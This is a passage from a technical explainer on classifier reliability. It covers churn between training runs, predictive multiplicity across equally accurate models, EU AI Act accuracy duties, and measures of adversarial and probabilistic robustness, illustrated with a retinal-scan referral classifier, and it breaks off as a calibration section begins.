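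Prastalo and Jablonka's own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together, each on its own bootstrap, and penalises them for disagreeing. It minimises

$$L = L_A + L_B + \lambda D$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the usual losses of the two networks, $D$ measures the difference between their predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The final prediction is the average of the two. The churn in the table is between separately trained pairs, not between the two partners in a pair.

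Bagging two networks is a fair comparison for joint training because both use the same amount of data and computing. Joint training had lower churn on seven of the eight tasks that the researchers had not used to choose $\lambda$, with a median further reduction of 45%. Compared with bagging five networks, it did better on five of these tasks and worse on three. Joint training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points.

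A penalty for disagreement can also push a classifier towards Turney's constant answer. A $\lambda$ of 300 worked for the small networks but lowered accuracy by 26 points when a pretrained network classified bird photographs, and the researchers had to reduce it to 10. Churn fell most in relative terms, by more than 80%, on the two brain-entry sets, where 78% of the molecules belong to one class. Two networks can agree more often on these sets by predicting the common class more often. Before using this method, a clinic should check how many of the patients who need referral the trained pair still identifies.

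### Five models and four patients

A developer can also keep the data and change the model. Papers call the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. If $g_0$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\,g : \text{accuracy}(g) \geq \text{accuracy}(g_0) - \varepsilon\,\}$$

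Predictive multiplicity means that models in this set decide individual cases differently. Suppose the developer of the scan classifier has five models, A to E, that are equally accurate on the whole test set, and the clinic has installed A. The table shows the label each model gives to four patients, where R is "referral" and N is "no referral". Each model is wrong about exactly one of the four.

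| Patient | Correct label | A | B | C | D | E | Conflict ratio | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | R | R | R | R | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | N | R | N | N | N | N | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | R | R | N | N | R | R | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | N | N | N | N | R | R | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last two columns describe individual patients:

- The conflict ratio, which Frohnapfel and colleagues propose, is the share of models that vote for the less popular label. Two of the five models vote against referring patient 3, so the ratio is 0.4. The highest possible value is 0.5.
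- Self-consistency is the probability that two models agree on a patient. Cooper and colleagues (2024) define it for models trained on different samples of the same size. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extend it to any finite set of models by counting pairs. The five models form ten pairs, and four of these agree on patient 3.

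Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) introduced two measures for a whole group of patients in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*:

- Ambiguity is the share of patients for whom at least one model in the set would change the label. Here it is three out of four, or 75%.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that would change if the clinic replaced the installed model with one other model from the set. Replacing A with B changes the labels of patients 2 and 3, and no other replacement changes more than two, so the discrepancy is 50%.

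Ambiguity is higher because it counts every patient whose decision would change under at least one possible replacement, although the clinic can install only one model at a time. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10 and found ambiguity of up to about 50%. The networks were about 86% accurate, so two typical ones could disagree on at most 28% of the pictures. A clinic that reports only ambiguity could therefore greatly exaggerate how many decisions one replacement would change.

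Averaged over the four patients, self-consistency is 0.6, which means that two random models disagree on 40% of the labels. Singh and Castillo derived the lowest average that a set of models can have, given its error rate. If $K$ models make an average of $\mu$ mistakes per person, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$, then

$$\text{average self-consistency} \geq 1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - \delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

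When $r$ models are wrong about a person, $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person. The total number of disagreeing pairs is highest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. In the example, $\mu$ is 1.25 and the bound is 0.55. The models would reach this bound if three of the patients were each misclassified by exactly one model and the fourth by two.

Real models can be much more consistent than the bound requires. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a program that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. From the records of 17,542 releases they derived 78 simple scoring systems that were similarly accurate on the training data and gave similar error rates across groups. Two systems chosen at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them. The systems assigned quite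 different weights to an inmate's characteristics, but they disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

The scoring systems the search started from were right about only 65% of the people released in 2019, so agreement of 91% is not evidence of similarly high accuracy. A set of 78 models with 65% accuracy could agree as little as about 54% of the time. The high agreement is therefore mostly a sign that the systems make the same mistakes.

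### Which models to sample

Nobody can list every near-optimal neural network, so researchers measure multiplicity on a sample of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how the sampling method affects the result, using artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The data formed three clusters. One contained only the first class, another only the second, and the middle one contained both in equal numbers with nothing to tell them apart. A good sample of models should therefore give conflict ratios of 0.5 in the middle cluster and 0 in the other two.

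The researchers first trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying the seed, the depth of the tree and the rule for choosing questions. Their predictions matched far too often in the middle cluster. Trees each trained on a new sample of 8,000 points gave nearly the right conflict ratios, and just 200 trees trained on small bootstrap samples came close. On American employment data, varying only the models again revealed the fewest conflicts.

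A small, varied sample can thus be more informative than a large, uniform one. For some simple decision trees, an algorithm can list the whole Rashomon set. On data about criminal reoffending, it found a set of more than two million trees, with an ambiguity of 52% across the set. A set of only 500 trees from ordinary training had an ambiguity of 48%. RisCanvi's 78 alternatives all came from the same training records and had to satisfy extra conditions on fairness and on the direction of each characteristic's effect. With more varied data, their agreement would probably be lower than 91%.

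The number of near-equal models does not reliably indicate how much they disagree. On three tabular datasets, Apicella and colleagues usually found fewer models within the tolerance when they varied the starting weights than when they varied the order of the examples, but these smaller sets of models had higher ambiguity.

### How close is close enough

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also a choice. Raising it never reduces ambiguity, because it can only allow more models, and adding a model never removes a conflict. Apicella and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity rose at first and then levelled off, so the exact choice mattered little above a certain tolerance.

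Frohnapfel and colleagues used a tolerance of ten percentage points, which seems far too large. Their best tree on the employment data was 77.6% accurate, so the set could include trees that are 67.6% accurate. With the same tolerance, the scan classifier's Rashomon set would include the useless program that always answers "no referral", because it is 80% accurate. Every patient the real classifier refers would then count as a conflict.

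The best score can also be partly luck. In the artificial data, half of the labels are unpredictable, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above about 75%, but the best tree scored 78.2% on the 2,000 test points. A strict tolerance measured from that score would have excluded trees whose true accuracy was as high as any other tree's.

Developers can instead fix an absolute limit, such as a maximum error on the training data, and this can reverse the results. Earlier studies found more multiplicity on tasks where the classes overlap more. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, found the reverse when they compared slightly different versions of one data set under a shared limit. Suppose that two versions differ in a single example, and that every good model has a higher loss on that example in the second version. Some models may then exceed the limit, and none can newly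 meet it, so ambiguity cannot rise. Ganesh and colleagues proved this for one changed example. For several changed examples it is a conjecture, which their experiments support.

The earlier findings still hold because they are relative to the best model for each task. A report of low multiplicity therefore means little unless it includes the rule for which models count. If that rule sets an absolute limit, a developer could lower the measured multiplicity by making the data worse.

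Routine data preparation also affects how often predictions conflict. When Ganesh and colleagues compared ways of filling in missing values in an income-prediction task, the share of people who received conflicting predictions ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on the method.

### Arbitrary or merely uncertain

Patient 3 needs a specialist, and three of the five models would send the patient to one. If the clinic had installed B, which is just as accurate as A, the patient would have gone home. Some researchers call such a decision arbitrary. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, cite earlier writers who saw a "crisis of justifiability". A lender cannot defend refusing a loan by citing its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would have approved it. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that models that disagree strongly about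 a person cannot make a meaningful decision about that person.

Others think the disagreement reveals a fault that can be repaired, or a case that was uncertain all along. Haghighat and colleagues build on an argument by Roth and colleagues (2023). Suppose one model gives a group of borrowers a 70% chance of repaying and another gives the same group 30%. Whatever share of the group repays, at least one model is wrong by 20 points or more. If 65% repay, the second model is further off, and raising its predictions for the group by 35 points lowers its average squared error there by $0.35^2$, or about 0.12. Each such correction reduces the error, which cannot fall below zero, so the corrections eventually end. By then, the models no longer differ much on any sizeable group.

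Haghighat and colleagues turned this into a practical method. It repeatedly takes the two models whose predictions differ most, uses held-back labels to find which one is worse where they differ, and moves that model's predictions towards the labels and the average of all the models. Disagreement often fell close to zero, while accuracy remained competitive. However, an optional step is questionable because it replaces a held-back label with the models' average prediction when nearly all of them differ from the label. Later corrections then partly test the models against their own predictions, which makes a mistake they all share harder to find.

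Roth's argument is convincing for probabilities, provided that enough people in the disputed group have known outcomes. It doesn't settle whether to refer a patient when every model estimates a 50% chance that the patient needs it. The clinic should decide by weighing the harm of a missed referral against the harm of a false alarm. If one missed referral is as bad as ten false alarms, the clinic should refer everyone with a chance above one in eleven, and this patient is far above that threshold. Some of the apparent arbitrariness comes from using 0.5 as the threshold out of habit.

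Good models probably disagree mostly because some cases are uncertain. The alternatives to RisCanvi disagreed mostly about people near the threshold, and the trees in the artificial data disagreed where the classes were indistinguishable. But trees trained on the same sample gave many of those indistinguishable points the same label, because of chance patterns in that sample. Disagreement is therefore a good sign that a case is uncertain, but agreement is a much weaker sign that it is not.

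Some remedies always resolve disagreement between models in the same direction. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produces, following the legal principle that doubt favours the defendant. Compared with the original scoring systems, this lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. A clinic that wanted to favour the patient would do the opposite and refer anyone whom at least one model refers. Among the four patients, it would correctly refer patient 3 and unnecessarily refer patients 2 and 4.

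Averaging the models is more neutral, and a majority vote happens to be right for all four patients. But two small groups of models can still produce different majority votes on a case near the decision boundary, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) caution in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*.

Making every model agree can do harm. If all employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects will be rejected by all of them. Ganesh and colleagues describe a proposal by Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025), who prefer models that differ when many organisations decide or when the question is one of values, and models that agree when there is a single decision-maker or a factual answer. Whether a retina is diseased is a factual question, so the proposal favours agreement for a clinic making that diagnosis.

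### What EU law asks about a single person

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity is relevant to the European Union's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers, the organisations that develop the systems, must declare in the instructions for use each system's accuracy and how they measured it. The robustness duty requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. The cybersecurity duty covers attacks such as tampering with training data or designing inputs that cause mistakes.

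The European Commission's request for technical standards explains that "accuracy" here means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and that the share of correct answers is only one measure of this. But Article 15 seems to require consistency in overall performance. Two versions of the scan classifier that are each 90% accurate could meet that requirement while disagreeing about 100 patients in 1,000.

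Frohnapfel and colleagues cite two other provisions as the basis for a duty towards individuals. Article 11 and Annex IV require the technical documentation to include "degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe performance for specific persons "when appropriate". They suggest that providers supply a few alternative models with each system, so that a hospital can calculate a conflict ratio for every patient and involve a human when the ratio is high.

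The legal argument is weaker than their quotations suggest, and using the conflict ratio is easier to defend as good practice than as a legal duty. Both passages quoted from the 2024 Act continue with the words "or groups of persons", which Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out. A provider could plausibly comply by reporting accuracy separately for men and women or for different age groups. The conflict ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, since a patient whom every model gets wrong has a ratio of 0. The researchers present it as only one possible way to comply, and they accept that expecting hospitals to use it goes beyond the Act.

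The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The later date would apply to the scan classifier if it counts as a high-risk medical device.

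## Whether a small change to the input changes the decision

The same classifier can give a patient a different label when the input changes slightly. Two photographs of an eye taken within a minute, for example, differ slightly because the patient moves or the light changes. Researchers call a small change to an input a perturbation, and a resulting change of label a flip. They call a classifier "robust" if perturbations do little harm to its performance, but the word covers three different quantities, and the same classifier can score nearly 100% on one and 0% on another.

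### Flip rate, robust accuracy and probabilistic robustness

Let $f(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct label. The flip rate is the share of ordinary changes, such as blur or a brighter lamp, that alter the label. If $t$ is a change drawn at random from a list of ordinary ones, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \Pr_{x,\,t}\left[f(t(x)) \neq f(x)\right]$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly whatever change somebody makes within a size limit $\gamma$:

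$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\leq\gamma} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the list of amounts added to the pixel values, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. Researchers usually measure the size $\|\delta\|$ as either the largest change to any single value or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

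Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the label is correct after a random change within the limit:

$$PR(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta)=y\right]$$

One minus this figure is the probability that a random change leads to an error. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages it over only the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly before any change.

A toy classifier receives one number per patient, from 0 to 10, and outputs "referral" (R) if the number is at least 5 and "no referral" (N) otherwise. The ordinary changes are adding or subtracting 0.3. The size limit is 1, and random changes are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

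| Input | Correct label | Label given | Flips under ordinary changes | Correct after the worst change | Chance of being correct after a random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | N | N | 0 of 2 | yes | 1 |
| 4.5 | N | N | 0 of 2 | no | 0.75 |
| 5.2 | R | R | 1 of 2 | no | 0.6 |
| 5.5 | N | R | 0 of 2 | no | 0.25 |
| 8.0 | R | R | 0 of 2 | yes | 1 |

The toy classifier is 80% accurate. Its flip rate is 10%, its robust accuracy is 40%, and its probabilistic robustness is 84%, or 72% if the average includes the patient it mislabels even before the input is changed. The ordinary changes never flip that patient's label, so the mistake counts as a success in the flip rate.

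### Blur, noise and bad light

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built two test sets that became the model for later work on ordinary changes. The first, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. It measures errors, not flips. Fog hides an object more than extra brightness does, so the researchers divide a classifier's error rates $E_{s,c}$ for damage $c$, summed over the severity levels $s$, by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

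$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

For ResNet-50, a much newer network than AlexNet, this ratio averaged 77% over the 15 kinds of damage. On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much accuracy each network lost to the damage, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

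Their second test set, ImageNet-P, turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of frames that the classifier labels differently from the previous frame, or from the clean photograph if the change is random noise. The researchers use "flip rate" for the ratio of this probability to AlexNet's.

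Ordinary damage to images still lowers the accuracy of much newer models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday editing, such as compression and changes of contrast. These models turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use, and the edits changed the numbers enough to lower the accuracy of classifiers built on them. According to *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), one version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, is 55% accurate on ImageNet-C's brightness changes and 13% accurate on its random noise. Its average over all kinds of damage is 26%, which is a poor estimate of its accuracy for a clinic whose only problem is bad light.

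*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends the method to 49 kinds of damage and to models that answer questions about pictures. On one set of questions, the best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, made 63% as many errors as the reference model. The ranking changed when models were compared by how much of the benefit of seeing the picture they lost when it was damaged. A model can therefore make the fewest errors on damaged pictures mainly because it is good at the task, rather than because damage affects it less.

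### Searching for the worst change

Nobody can try every change within a size limit, so testers search for a harmful one. The standard search, projected gradient descent, resembles training, except that it alters the pixels and leaves the weights alone:

1. Calculate how the loss on the correct label would respond to a change in each pixel value.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
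3. Pull back any value that has gone beyond the size limit.
4. Repeat until the label is wrong or the steps run out.

When an attack fails to change the classifier's decision on an input, a different attack may still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

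The public ranking RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust, so that results are comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the ranking. On CIFAR-10, where an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, the most robust model was 93.6% accurate on clean pictures and 75.3% accurate under attack. The usual limit for ImageNet is 4 steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin-L, one of the strongest models, was 79.7% accurate on clean pictures and 62.3% accurate under attack, on a sample of 1,000 photographs.

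These models are robust mostly because of adversarial training, which means training on the results of such searches. This training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is approximate, because more than half of the comparisons there used a similar design rather than the same one. A clinic that used a robust model would have this lower accuracy even if nobody ever tampered with a photograph.

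### Random changes within the limit

Probabilistic robustness is the easiest of the three quantities to estimate. The tester adds random noise to each input many times and counts the correct labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for 229 models. The table shows their results for one type of network on CIFAR-10. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.03 is about 8 steps out of 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Probabilistic robustness, limit 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, limit 0.12 |
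|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Random changes of a given size hardly ever alter the ordinary network's decision, but an attacker can make it mislabel every picture with changes of the same size. The researchers also conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they doubt that methods aimed directly at it are much needed in practice.

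That conclusion depends on leaving out the pictures that each network mislabels without noise. Multiplying clean accuracy by probabilistic robustness gives roughly the share of all pictures that a network labels correctly under noise, since noise seldom corrects a mistake. At the smaller limit, this share is 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. The order reverses only with much heavier noise, where the ordinary network's share is 45% and the adversarially trained network's is 80%.

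Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train directly for probabilistic robustness. Like ordinary adversarial training, their method trains on harmful changes, but it gives less weight to the most extreme ones. Compared with ordinary adversarial training of the same type of network on CIFAR-10, it raised probabilistic robustness from 95.3% to 95.5% at the lowest noise level tested and from 77.0% to 80.6% at the highest. Accuracy under a worst-case search fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. They accept this loss because they think the usual method concentrates too much on rare extremes, but the loss is large if anyone might attack the system.

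### Why random tests miss the worst change

The gap between 97.6% and 0% comes largely from geometry. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat near this point and lies at a distance $\varepsilon$. The worst change is a step of length $\varepsilon$ straight towards the boundary.

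A step in a random direction goes almost entirely sideways. If its length is $L$, the squares of its 3,072 components add up to $L^2$, and on average each component has an equal share. The component that points towards or away from the boundary therefore has a typical size of

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx \frac{L}{55}$$

A random step must be about 55 times as long as the worst-case step to have the same typical effect. Even then, only about one random step in six crosses the decision boundary, because half lead away from it and many of the others fall short.

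Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for random steps drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ in $n$ dimensions:

$$\Pr[\text{flip}] \leq \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

With 3,072 dimensions and random changes up to five times as long as the shortest one that flips the label, the upper bound on the chance of a flip is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$. If 30,000 random changes cause no flip, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one random change in 10,000 would cause one. But a change one-fifth as long, in a particular direction, might still flip the label.

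The researchers checked this on real networks by training a separate one to tell apart each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For typical pairs, the networks were about 96% accurate, and a simple attack succeeded on 90% of the test pictures. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each successfully attacked picture. With changes up to five times as large as the successful attack, the network's decision flipped at least once for only 2.6% of the pictures. With changes up to ten times as large, it flipped at least once for 41%.

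These shares are small for so many attempts, but much larger than a flat boundary allows. At ten times the length, a flat boundary would let the decision flip for at most about one picture in 5,000. Real boundaries probably bend around the pictures, and a simple attack may also miss the shortest step. The flat model explains why random testing is weak, but its numbers are not reliable estimates for a real network.

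Good separation between classes makes a classifier's sensitivity to small changes harder to detect with random tests. Sutton and colleagues analysed an artificial case in which the two classes touch and many inputs lie close to the boundary. Random changes to the inputs flip about the same share of labels, however many dimensions there are. If a fixed gap separates the inputs from the boundary, that share shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, but an attacker still needs only a change slightly larger than the gap. Adding random noise during training lowered the networks' accuracy considerably and left them nearly as easy to attack.

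### Proving that no small change can flip the label

A proof avoids the weaknesses of both kinds of search. The international report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) surveys statistical, empirical and formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) deals with the formal ones, which use mathematical proof, and explains how to select, apply and manage them. Exact proofs are very slow for large networks. Randomized smoothing makes a proof feasible by replacing the classifier with a vote:

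1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Have the original classifier label each copy.
3. Output the most common label.

Suppose there are two classes and the winning label has a probability $p$ of more than one half under the noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

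can alter the result of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share $p$ of the curve lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The proof considers the worst case, as conservative Bayesian inference does. Among all classifiers that give the winning label probability $p$ on noisy copies of the input, the one most vulnerable to a change $\delta$ gives the other label to every copy beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The change then reduces the winning label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the standard normal curve below $z$. This probability stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $R$.

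Smoothing can use random noise to certify against the worst change, although Sutton and colleagues argue that methods of this kind need exponentially many samples as the number of dimensions grows. Their argument applies when the random steps are only a few times as long as the attack. Smoothing's steps are much longer, because it adds noise of size $\sigma$ to every pixel value. In 3,072 dimensions the noise has a total length of about $55\sigma$, enough to push a picture by a typical distance of $\sigma$ towards a flat boundary, so a nearby boundary affects the vote. The certificate covers only the vote, and the original classifier may be as fragile as before.

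Such heavy noise lowers accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed ImageNet classifier that was 67% accurate. For 49% of photographs, they could certify that the label was correct and that changes of length up to 0.5 would not alter it. With another version, they could do this for 12% of photographs at length 3. The probability of the winning label also has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate takes many runs of the classifier and has a small chance of being wrong.

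Newer methods reduce these drawbacks. One uses an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned pictures differ from real ones in ways that mislead the classifier. They trained it on the most misleading cases and set new records for certified accuracy on three standard data sets, including ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use no noise. They build networks whose scores cannot change faster than the input does, so the certificates don't depend on chance, and they have scaled these networks to between one and two billion weights. On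 ImageNet, for changes of length 1, their certified accuracy is up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this kind.

Certificates tend to understate robustness, though it is hard to tell by how much. In tests of a program that detects network intrusions, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 59% to 82%, while 91% to 100% of correct answers stayed correct under actual attacks. Part of the gap arises because certified accuracy also counts initial mistakes and abstentions as failures. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so a better attacker might have changed more answers.

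### When nobody is attacking

Some researchers think worst-case figures greatly overstate the risk in most uses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that many applications only need to keep the risk from harmful changes acceptably low, not eliminate such changes. A failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs, and a camera has practically no chance of producing the one pattern in 3,072 dimensions that a gradient search would find. A classifier can therefore have a robust accuracy of 0% and a very low failure rate.

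For a clinic that takes its own photographs, this argument is right about robust accuracy. It is weaker as an argument for using probabilistic robustness instead, because cameras do not add independent noise to each pixel either. A dirty lens or a weak lamp alters thousands of pixels together, which can flip labels that random noise leaves unchanged. The flip rate under realistic changes is therefore the most relevant of the three measures for this clinic.

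The worst-case change to an input matters when someone gains from a wrong label, as in spam, fraud or intrusion detection. It could also matter for medical images if payment depended on the diagnosis. An attacker chooses changes deliberately, so no probability distribution over harmless noise describes the risk.

### Labels that ought to change

All three measures assume that the change to the input doesn't alter the correct label. If it does, the classifier's decision should change too. The program that always answers "no referral" has an infinite certified radius and, if the correct labels stay fixed, a robust accuracy of 80% at any size limit.

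Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that serious classifiers can have this fault too. They studied a network for handwritten digits with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter its correct label. They then altered digits by hand within that limit, for instance to make a 3 look like a 5, and asked people to read the results. People changed their answer for 88% of the altered digits, and the network agreed with them on only 12%. On digits altered by a program, it agreed on 60%. The proof was valid, but the limit allowed changes that turned one digit into another, so keeping the original label guaranteed wrong answers.

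A limit of 0.4 is extreme; the usual limit is 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03. For retinal scans, though, even a small limit can be too large, because an early sign of disease may be a red dot a few pixels wide. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of length 1 can alter 100 pixels by 25 steps each, which could be enough to draw or erase a faint dot. A certificate of that size for a healthy eye might therefore cover some images of a diseased one.

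A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With a perfect measure, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes, so anyone could classify a new image correctly from its nearest labelled neighbour.

Robustness to small changes doesn't guarantee that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet models and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each model matched their choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two models agreed with each choice, but no model did noticeably better than the rest. Seventeen other robust models, which played no part in making the pictures,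 provide a fairer comparison. They matched people's choices 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### Choosing the changes and the size limit

The limits of 8 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet are conventions that let researchers compare models. They aren't based on measurements of any camera or attacker, and the ISO/IEC documents don't specify how much change a clinic's classifier should tolerate. Justifying a limit requires evidence that the changes it allows don't alter the correct label and that the classifier could plausibly encounter them.

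Even well-known tests can fail the first condition. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. A wrong label on such a picture is weak evidence of fragility. For retinal scans, specialists could diagnose a sample of the altered images without seeing the originals. The tester could then lower the limit on the size of the change until altering an image changed the diagnosis no more often than rereading the same image does.

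The second condition depends on where the classifier is used. Hendrycks and Dietterich define their measures with regard to how often each kind of damage occurs in the real world, but their benchmark gives all 15 kinds equal weight, including some, such as snow, that are irrelevant in an eye clinic. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes DeepBench, a tool that selects kinds of damage to suit the field of use. If attackers are the concern, the limit should instead reflect what they can alter and how much they could change without anyone noticing.

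A clinic can also measure the effect of ordinary changes without simulating them. It can photograph the same eye twice in one visit for each of 500 patients and run the classifier on both images. The share of patients who get two different labels is the flip rate for real changes under the clinic's own lighting, camera and staff. Because the eye is the same in both photographs, the correct label is the same too, unless one image fails to show the disease. The test doesn't need a specialist to label the images, but without those labels it can't detect patients whom the classifier gets wrong both times.

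## Whether stated confidence matches the rate of being right

A classifier can give the same label to two photographs of an eye and be wrong both times. A doctor who reads "referral, confidence 0.90" also needs to know whether the classifier is calibrated, meaning that labels with that confidence are right nine times in ten. Calibration here describes the confidence scores of one trained network, not the agreement between networks from many training runs.

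### Three definitions of calibration

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) distinguishes three definitions, which cover more and more of the classifier's output:

- Top-label calibration concerns only the predicted label. Of all inputs with confidence $c$, a share $c$ must have the correct label.
- Class-wise calibration takes each class separately. Of all inputs that the classifier gives a probability $p$ of belonging to class $j$, a share $p$ must belong to it.
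- Full calibration concerns the whole list of probabilities. Of all inputs that receive the list $(p_1, \dots, p_K)$, a share $p_j$ must belong to class $j$, for every $j$.

A classifier can pass the first test and fail the other two. Suppose 100 scans all have confidence 0.90:

| Label | Scans | Labels that are right | Stated probability of needing referral | Actual share needing referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
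| "Referral" | 50 | 40 | 0.90 | 80% |
| "No referral" | 50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0% |

Ninety of the 100 labels are right, which matches the 0.90 confidence stated for each, so the top label is calibrated. But only 80% of the patients given a 0.90 probability of needing referral actually need it, and none of those given a 0.10 probability do. The scan classifier may well have a similar fault, since 27% of its referrals are wrong, compared with only 5% of its "no referral" labels.

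With two classes, class-wise and full calibration are the same, because one probability determines the other. With 1,000 classes, hardly any two photographs receive the same list of probabilities, which makes full calibration very hard to check. According to *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021), researchers almost never measure full calibration. Most of the figures below are for the top label.

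### The expected calibration error

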